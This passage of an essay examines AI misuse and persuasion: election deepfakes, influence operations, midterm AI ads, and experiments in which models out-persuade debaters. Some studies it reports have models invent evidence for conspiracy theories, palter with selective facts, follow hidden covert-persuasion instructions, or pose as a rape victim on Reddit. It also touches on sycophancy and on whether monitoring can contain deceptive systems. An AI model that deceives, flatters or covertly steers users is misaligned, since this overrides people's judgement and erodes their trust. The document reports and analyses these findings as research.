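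Narayanan and Kapoor base their remedy for misuse on the example of phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. An attacker asks a model to write a persuasive email to an employee of a large company. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or theft, because that depends on what the attacker does with it afterwards. Refusing all such requests to avoid helping thieves would also deny help to honest people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should act after the email is written, through email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff who can recognise phishing.

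This argument is convincing for phishing, where nearly everyone wants the filter to work. Political persuasion has no obvious equivalent filter. Parties legally pay for television slots and social media placements, and few people would want a filter that removed persuasive advertisements from them.

### What the critics say

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor judged the speed of adoption by the most cautious users. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, signs a contract and trains its staff, but a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion on a treatment plan just asks. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

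Narayanan and Kapoor read the evidence differently. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one point more than the year before. They add that malpractice law and professional codes keep doctors from handing over their judgement. Whichever survey is closer to the truth, that reply depends on safeguards that apply to doctors but not to a voter who photographs a ballot and asks a chatbot what to do.

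A second dispute concerns persuasion. If an AI system could talk anyone into anything, auditors and circuit breakers would be of little use, because the system could talk people out of using them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". In the tests they discuss, people either said whether they believed a claim after talking to a model, which required no sacrifice, or decided whether to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Neither test shows that a model could persuade people to act against their own interests, for example by convincing a night guard to unlock a laboratory.

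The AI Futures Project sees no reason why persuasion should be limited to the human level. It argues that someone who had only met the people of one village could not have predicted a person as persuasive as Ronald Reagan. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a biological limit. In their view, human ability includes the tools people use, so better AI also makes people more persuasive.

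*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique posted online, objects that this makes the claim true by definition, because every advance in AI also counts as an advance for the people using it. Garry Kasparov defended human-computer chess teams in the same way, but the humans eventually stopped adding anything, as Gwern also describes. The critique also argues that the prediction is already proving false, citing an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most debates, and several suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

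The critics have the stronger case on opinions. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) reports newer experiments in which models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and also raised more money for charity. But the prediction was about acts against self-interest, and a small donation hardly counts as one. Although the suicides are the gravest acts of this kind, a death after conversations with a chatbot does not by itself establish that the chatbot caused it, and there is no trained human persuader to compare the chatbot with.

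Even if the prediction holds, it may not be reassuring. A system only as persuasive as a good salesman would have more influence than any salesman if it never tired and could talk to a million people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this when they say they are unsure how much to allow for people's limited patience.

The critics' third complaint is about control. The AI Futures Project accepts audits and monitoring for systems of roughly human ability, but compares relying on them for more capable ones to using good passwords to defend against a foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about their employees' loyalty. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by an AI system as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine the system's internals, which no agency can do with its employees.

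In 2026 the argument moved to what governments should do. The journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. He agreed that its economic effects would be slow, but thought its risks in areas such as hacking and biology could justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their case on misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb an attack. It had never depended on slow adoption, they said, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

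They oppose strict limits because the limits would gain little time. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities from the public would have to license releases and perhaps restrict research. They point out that the United States once treated encryption software as an arms export, and that the same software later made online banking possible. They would rather see money go to hospitals, schools and power grids that cannot defend themselves. They admit that governments have so far done little of this, but blame slow policymaking rather than the idea.

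That admission weakens the inference that misuse can be remedied because humans remain in control. Institutions may be able to protect people from misuse and still fail to do so. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept something close to this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform, and they want training models to behave well to be only one of several defences. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan also says that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. The 2025 guide contained a similar caveat in a footnote.

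Ethan Zuckerman sympathises with the thesis but dislikes the word "normal". He wrote in Prospect in 2025 that it suggests AI behaves in understandable ways, and gave Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, as a counterexample. For about a day that May, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. But xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, so a person seems to have caused this harm.

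### A fake president on the telephone

People most expected misuse in elections, where several cases are well documented. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The call told them to save their vote for November, which falsely implied that voting in the primary would stop them from voting then.

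Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the recording. He paid a New Orleans magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make it with voice-cloning software, and Carpenter said the work took less than 20 minutes. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but the campaign denied knowing about the call. Kramer said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

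Kramer chose the aim, and the software copied a voice. Nobody measured how many people stayed home because of the calls. Biden won easily, even though his supporters had to write in his name. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law against artificial voices in automated calls covered AI voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

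The argument from misuse fits cases like this best. There would have been no call without Kramer, but a human impressionist could have replaced the software for somewhat more money.

### Influence operations and the Breakout Scale

In a covert influence operation, a government or company poses as ordinary people to sway public opinion. OpenAI published its first report on such operations in May 2024, describing five that had used its models. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and the Israeli company Stoic ran the fifth. The operators chose the messages and audiences, and used the models to write comments and articles, translate them and help fix code.

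OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which sorts them by how far their material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the material has travelled |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays within one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without reaching new communities |
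| 3 | It reaches new communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It provokes a policy response or another concrete action, or calls for violence |

None of the five operations scored above 2. Tadepalli finds them hilariously ineffective and notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. In February 2025, OpenAI described a later, less obscure operation of Chinese origin that had placed Spanish-language articles critical of the United States in mainstream Latin American newspapers, sometimes as sponsored content.

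Nimmo's scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. He designed it for social media, but Kramer's call would fall in category 6 because it led a federal agency to act. Yet most people who heard about the call learned at the same moment that it was fake. A quiet operation that changed the minds of 500 people in a single online group would stay in category 1.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

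The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, judged in 2025 that AI had not disrupted the 2024 American elections but would probably matter more in later ones. Campaigns did use far more of it in the November 2026 midterms. A November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact found that campaigns feared how the press and the public would react to their use of AI. By June 2026 that fear was fading, partly because the Trump administration regularly used AI images itself.

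The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, tried to count advertisements made or enhanced with AI by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes, which are videos that show people doing or saying things they never did. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), published in late May, reported at least $19.7 million in spending on these advertisements and called the figure "surely an undercount". By early September the total had passed $80 million for at least 164 advertisements, according to the group's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final figure of $187 million, more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent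 of the advertisements.

Total advertising spending passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI advertisements accounted for less than 3 percent of it. The September figures work out to nearly half a million dollars per advertisement. Since AI makes production cheap, most of that money presumably bought airtime, as it does in ordinary campaign advertising.

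A National Republican Senatorial Committee advertisement showed a computer-altered version of James Talarico, the Texas Democrat running for the Senate, beaming in front of a Texas flag and reciting posts he had written on social media years earlier. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that Talarico never filmed the video. It is debatable whether this was misuse. The posts were real and the committee labelled the video "AI-generated" on screen, but viewers could easily think that Talarico had recently smiled and said these things to a camera.

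Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, had posted a cruder video in January. The Texas Tribune describes it as showing his Republican rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. Few viewers can have taken it for real footage, and it worked more like a cartoon. The committee and Paxton each chose the target and the message, and used an AI system to make the pictures.

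Some campaigns also let chatbots talk to voters by text message. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and that between 10 and 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters targeted, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of at least an hour. The voters who stayed that long may have been unusually open to persuasion, or may just have had time to spare. The figures do not measure how many voters changed their minds. They also do not show that the chatbot did worse than a volunteer would have, since that comparison requires the reply rate to texts from people.

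### How much the small effects prove

According to Tadepalli, campaigns acknowledged that their AI advertisements had not been very effective. He also argues that if the advertisements had changed minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans, who paid for most of them, and the polls would have missed part of it. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

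This is a weak test. Polls go wrong for many reasons, such as a poor guess about who will turn out. What one observes is the sum of all of them:

error against the Democrats = error from other causes − late Republican gain from AI advertising

An observed polling error of 4 points could mean that the advertisements gained no votes and other causes produced the whole error, or that they gained 1 point and offset part of a 5-point error. Campaigns had also been running AI advertisements for months, so October polls would already have counted voters won over in September, and their effect wouldn't appear as a gap between the polls and the result. Parties also tend to spend most where they fear losing, so heavy spending can coincide with bad results even when the spending helps.

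A campaign could test whether an AI advertisement changes votes by withholding it from some areas at random and comparing the results. To isolate AI's contribution, it would also have to show other areas an ordinary advertisement with the same message. Without such trials, the midterms are still evidence against a large effect, which is unlikely because a swing of many points towards the party with the AI advertisements would have been hard to miss. The midterm results cannot rule out an effect of half a point, which is enough to decide a close race.

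The evidence also leaves out undetected operations. OpenAI can report only what it finds on its own systems, and an operator who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves no trace there. The operations that investigators catch may also be clumsier than the ones they miss. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, discovered hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts persuaded anyone, and he may well be right, but nobody measured their effect.

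His explanation for the lack of results is that people in experiments have agreed to listen, while people at home can shut the door or delete the text. That is plausible, but it applies to targets, whose attention a campaign has to win. A user who asks a chatbot about the candidates has already given it attention and probably some trust. The failure of campaign chatbots in the midterms is therefore weak evidence of how much influence a chatbot has over people who come to it for advice.

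Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that many people had predicted AI would soon manipulate elections, and that this had "not materialized". Most observers were instead surprised by the harms of AI companions and of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They meant to show how hard it is to predict social effects, but the contrast also counts against the premise that recorded harms have human authors, at least on the strict reading. No outside abuser told those chatbots to flatter anyone, and it is doubtful that anyone at the companies wanted the damage that followed.

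### When people can deny the truth

Fakes can do harm even if they fool nobody. Once people know that software can fabricate a convincing recording, a politician caught on a genuine one can say that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally near Detroit, which thousands of people had attended.

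Fake recordings can make real ones much less convincing, even to a voter who reasons correctly and never believes a fake. Suppose the voter cannot tell real recordings from fake ones by looking at them. If 1 in 100 scandalous recordings is fake, the voter should be 99 percent confident that any one of them is real. If half are fake, the voter should be only 50 percent confident, even when the recording is real.

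In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants had read about the scandal in a text report, but generally not when they had seen a video. The experiments took place before convincing fake videos became cheap to make, so video may now offer less protection against such denials.

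The liar's dividend does not fit the definition of misuse well. A politician who dismisses real evidence as fake intends to deceive but need not use AI. The people who made the fakes that caused the general distrust may have wanted only to joke about Cornyn's dancing. People act at every step, but none of them uses AI to cause this particular harm. Because the blame is spread among so many people, punishing abusers one at a time, as the authorities tried to do with Kramer, would not help much.

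Disclosure rules are the institutional remedy that American states have tried most. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, describe a patchwork of state laws under which many AI advertisements carry no disclosure. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites a report that found no disclosure in more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos. Labelling every lawful fake would help voters recognise those fakes, but a politician could still claim that a genuine recording was an unlawful fake without a label. Rebutting that claim requires proof that the recording is real, such as a cryptographic signature that the camera adds when it records. However, most damaging recordings are made on whatever phone is in the room, which may not add such a signature.

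## Persuasion and its limits

Campaign chatbots had little visible effect on the 2026 midterms. In experiments, however, chatbots have changed people's minds more than professional persuaders did, using both true and invented statements.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion changes a person's mind by offering reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation changes their mind or actions by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Felix Simon draws almost the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) and notes that people often conflate the two. Coercion changes a person's options rather than their beliefs or judgement. For example, a robber's victim has a strong reason to hand over the wallet, but the robber created that reason by threatening to shoot.

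Suppose Claude had answered Mia Taylor's question about the Los Angeles mayoral race with ten true but unflattering facts about Nithya Raman. The answer would look like persuasion in that Taylor could have checked each fact, but she could not have checked the selection without doing the research she had asked Claude to do. If a leaflet from the Bass campaign had listed the same facts, she would have known to look for the other side. A chatbot that presents itself as even-handed gives no such warning, so the same facts come much closer to manipulation, at least if manipulation does not require an intention.

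Persuasion and coercion are hard to tell apart in the career of Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate before he became president. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Damon Binder, 2026) describes how Johnson found senators the committee seats they wanted, and how they knew he might do less for them if they displeased him. A senator who then voted with Johnson may have been accepting an offer or giving in to a threat. One test is whether refusing would have left the senator worse off than if Johnson had never approached him. A senator who only missed out on an extra favour would be no worse off, but one who lost a seat he already held would be. The test gets harder to apply once senators depend on Johnson's help, because nobody can say what they would have had without him.

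Manipulation and coercion can also occur together. For example, a fraudster might phone a pensioner, claim to be from the tax office and threaten her with arrest unless she pays today. She responds as she would to a real threat, but does so because she believes a lie. A chatbot that can only return text can do little more than bluff like this, whereas an agent with access to someone's files or bank account could make threats and carry them out.

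### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI model. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

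The human persuaders had considerable advantages. One group had won a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions everyone would argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

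| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still lost to it afterwards. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The coached group drew level only when the researchers also limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

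Speed probably matters because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well. These correlations rest on only 13 group averages, and long messages differ from short ones in other ways, so they do not prove that the number of claims caused the difference in persuasiveness. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

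This finding is hard to fit within the definition of persuasion. Each of the 37 claims is a reason that a reader could inspect in principle, but hardly anyone can check them all in 14 minutes. A conversation may therefore consist entirely of such reasons and still succeed partly because nobody has time to examine them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations.

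Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months. By then, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from chance. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months.

### Arguing for candidates and conspiracy theories

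People may hold on to a preferred candidate more firmly than to an opinion about policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, a Nature study conducted around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. They randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations changed preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and Tadepalli puts the effect at several times that of a typical political advertisement.

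According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would have the same effect. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, warned that a model may have more information about one side than the other, and can then spread more falsehoods for one candidate even when instructed to be truthful.

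Simon describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants and 19 models, in which conversations moved attitudes by around 10 points out of 100. The conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, whereas tailoring the answers to a person's attitudes and background made little difference. This is somewhat reassuring to anyone who fears that a chatbot will find each person's psychological weak spot, but less so if the facts need not be true.

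In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had nearly the same effects.

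In an experiment, one participant was 49 percent confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. It fell to 10 percent after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. On average, these corrections lowered participants' confidence by more than the first conversations had raised it. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled may not receive such a correction.

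Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made a large difference. Arguing for the theories then raised belief in them by just 4.6 points, while arguing against them still lowered it by 11. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not really promote it and often argued against it instead. In the others, it made few plainly false claims but still convinced some people by combining suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. The ten unflattering facts about Raman would be another example, and a fact-checker who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

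In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories in 88 to 97 percent of the conversations in which they were told to. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 percent. It argued against the theory in most of the rest, and the people who talked to it ended up believing the theory 14 points less. Most of this difference presumably comes from how the companies trained their models. If so, a developer can partly decide in advance which way its model will influence people, even when somebody else writes the instructions.

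The participants were more careful in public than in private. When the researchers asked them to draft a social media post, the case against a theory made them much less likely to share a post supporting it. The case for a theory made them more likely to share such a post, but the effect was much smaller, even with models that had strongly increased their belief. People who trusted AI more were swayed more in either direction, but frequent users of AI were swayed less.

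### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had a conversation designed to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

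For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The remaining participants used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, 632 of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

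Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Researchers divide by it to compare results from different scales:

effect size = (average of persuaded group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

Answers in this experiment ran from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. The covert arguments therefore moved the average by 0.05 points (0.034 standard deviations), and the overt conversation moved it by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). The covert shift could mean that one person in twenty moved a full point while everyone else stayed put. If the answers followed a bell curve, the covert shift would move someone from the middle of the group past about 1 percent of the others, and the overt shift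 would move the same person past 14 percent.

Velez and colleagues also calculated what would happen in a referendum on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. The covert arguments would have shifted it by 1 point, well within the margin of error.

The covert arguments had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every user's chatbot home page, but 40 percent of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

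It is possible to correct for this. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on people who never received one, the average effect on those who did because of it was about:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is twice the original figure but only a fifth of the overt effect. The length of the arguments probably explains some of the remaining gap, because the sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in an overt one.

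Timing may matter just as much. The researchers measured the overt effect right after the conversation, but by the final survey many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among participants who had an opening for the subject in the day before that survey, the covert effect was 0.14 after the same correction. These people may differ from the others, so this is only weak evidence. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in their experiments that only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after several months. A seventh of 0.36 is 0.05, which is close to the covert result. Velez and colleagues dropped the follow-up they had planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted.

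The models themselves were persuasive enough. In an earlier week, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A covert instruction can therefore work when the user is already discussing the subject.

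Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade more openly to have much effect, and that this would put users off. Their evidence that it would put users off is mixed. People in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they sent about as many messages as the control group and trusted the chatbot about as much.

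The hidden instruction only just counts as steering, because the margin of error reaches down to zero. It came nowhere near directing anyone. But the experiment tested only one policy over eight weeks. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue such as abortion. They did not test personal decisions, such as whether to see a doctor or leave a job, where a user may ask for advice and act on it the same day.

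The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but two or three brief mentions per person are too few to tell us what years of use would do. The researchers also chose to keep the chatbot restrained. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, give it slanted sources or bias its answers on hundreds of subjects at once. But the researchers also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which made persuasion easier than it would normally be.

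### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks, like Tadepalli, that the hard part is getting someone's attention. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for an experiment probably don't hold their views very strongly, and that they treat the AI as a trusted source. The argument about attention is easiest to see as a product:

people persuaded = people approached × share who listen × share of listeners who change their minds

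Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts 100,000 voters and 1.7 percent reply, as happened in one midterm campaign. If a tenth of those who reply change their minds, the chatbot has persuaded 170 people. A chatbot with twice the skill would persuade 340, while an equally skilled one that got a tenth of the voters to reply would persuade 1,000.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs a campaign between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest for a technology that outperforms champion debaters, as one would expect if much of the money goes on finding people who will listen.

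AI has persuaded people well outside the laboratory in settings where it didn't have to win their attention. Linch cites an experiment by researchers in Zurich on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The researchers secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o, which seem to have changed more minds than 98 percent of human users did. The accounts also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, so much of this was manipulation. Linch points out that ethical rules keep most experiments from testing such methods, so experiments may understate what AI can do when unscrupulous people use it. Linch still places AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, because its effects in the world have been so small.

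A company that wanted its chatbot to push a candidate would have few natural openings to raise the subject, even with users who have already opened the chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and roughly one in 10,000 was a request for a voting recommendation.

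But when someone does ask, as Taylor did, the situation is more like the overt conversation than the covert one. People's limited attention is therefore a good reason to doubt that a chatbot can quietly promote a cause its users never bring up, but not a reason to dismiss its influence on the questions they ask it.

### Persuasion without trickery

People would also give more attention to a system they had good reasons to consult. Binder argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to show that it is in their interest, which is easiest when it is true. He thinks people are wrong to imagine persuasion as a dark art of finding the right words. An AI system could be far better than any person at finding actions that benefit both the user and either the system or whoever deploys it. It could then be very persuasive without lying. Binder regards this as a lower bound on how persuasive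 a system could be, since one willing to deceive could use both honest persuasion and deception.

He compares such a system to a market maker, a trader who is always ready to buy or sell shares. Sellers don't have to wait for a buyer, and the market maker earns the difference between the buying and selling prices. Johnson did something similar with the Senate's 203 committee seats. He learned who wanted which seat, arranged swaps that left senators better off, and gained influence in return. According to Binder, many senators disliked and distrusted Johnson, but this made little difference.

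The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might have something to trade. The 96 senators of Johnson's early years as leader formed 4,560 pairs, which a tireless politician could just about keep in mind. A million users would form about 500 billion pairs. Only software could search that many, and every user it helped would have a reason to come back and tell it more about what they wanted.

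Binder does not think that honesty would make this safe. Each person might gain from their own deal and still wish that the system did not become so powerful. But anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit and barely slow the system down, so most people would accept. Competition between systems could limit each one's influence, although he suspects that the best system would use its early gains to pull further ahead.

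His argument is a useful reply to anyone who equates dangerous influence with trickery. It also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about acts against self-interest could hold and still offer little reassurance, since a system of this kind would never need such acts. But no experiment has tested the argument, and it relies on a large supply of deals that benefit both sides. It also assumes that people can recognise a good deal. If only the system can tell whether a trade benefits the user, the user has to take its word and can no longer inspect the reasons it offers.

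### Power to influence and the will to use it

People chose which side the AI systems took in all of these experiments. Costello and colleagues told the models whether to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, and Velez and colleagues wrote the hidden instruction on basic income. The results therefore measure how much AI systems can influence people, but don't show whether a system would do so without being asked.

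GPT-5.2 argued against theories it had instructions to promote, most likely because of its training, since OpenAI would want its model to reject an instruction to deceive. The experiment shows that whoever writes the instructions does not always determine what the model argues for, but it gives no reason to think that the model had a goal of its own.

Google DeepMind (2026) came closer to the question by measuring a model's tendency to use manipulation (propensity) as well as how well the manipulation works (efficacy). Its researchers assigned participants to a model under explicit steering, a model under non-explicit steering, or no AI at all. A test of propensity can show whether a model uses manipulation when nobody has asked it to. To find out whether a model also chooses the goal, researchers would have to give it no side to argue and see whether it still pushed people consistently in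 one direction. Even then, they would have to rule out an ordinary slant from training, such as the one in the Dutch chatbots.

### How OpenAI and Google classify the risk

The large developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take when a model has them. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracked risks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI now handles persuasion through its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

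*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI's stated reason was narrower, that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this entirely unconvincing. Experiments since then have shown that persuasion is measurable. It probably fits worst with the last criterion, that the harm be immediate or irreversible, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. An election result, however, is hard to reverse once the winner has taken office.

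OpenAI has since begun to revise the framework again. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, after the company's Astra model had come close to a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still linked to the 2025 version.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that would reasonably lead to severe additional harm. Google labels the level exploratory and recommends fairly light protection against theft of such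 a model. It reasons that the harm would unfold slowly and that society could defend itself.

Despite their differences, both companies treat the danger mainly as misuse. Google lists manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. It has a separate category for models that might escape human control, but the abilities it lists there are stealth and awareness of the model's own situation, not persuasion. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to guard against misuse by its own staff. Those measures could stop a rogue employee from adding a hidden instruction like the one on basic income, but they would not stop a company from adding one that its leaders had approved.

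## Companies that direct users through their systems

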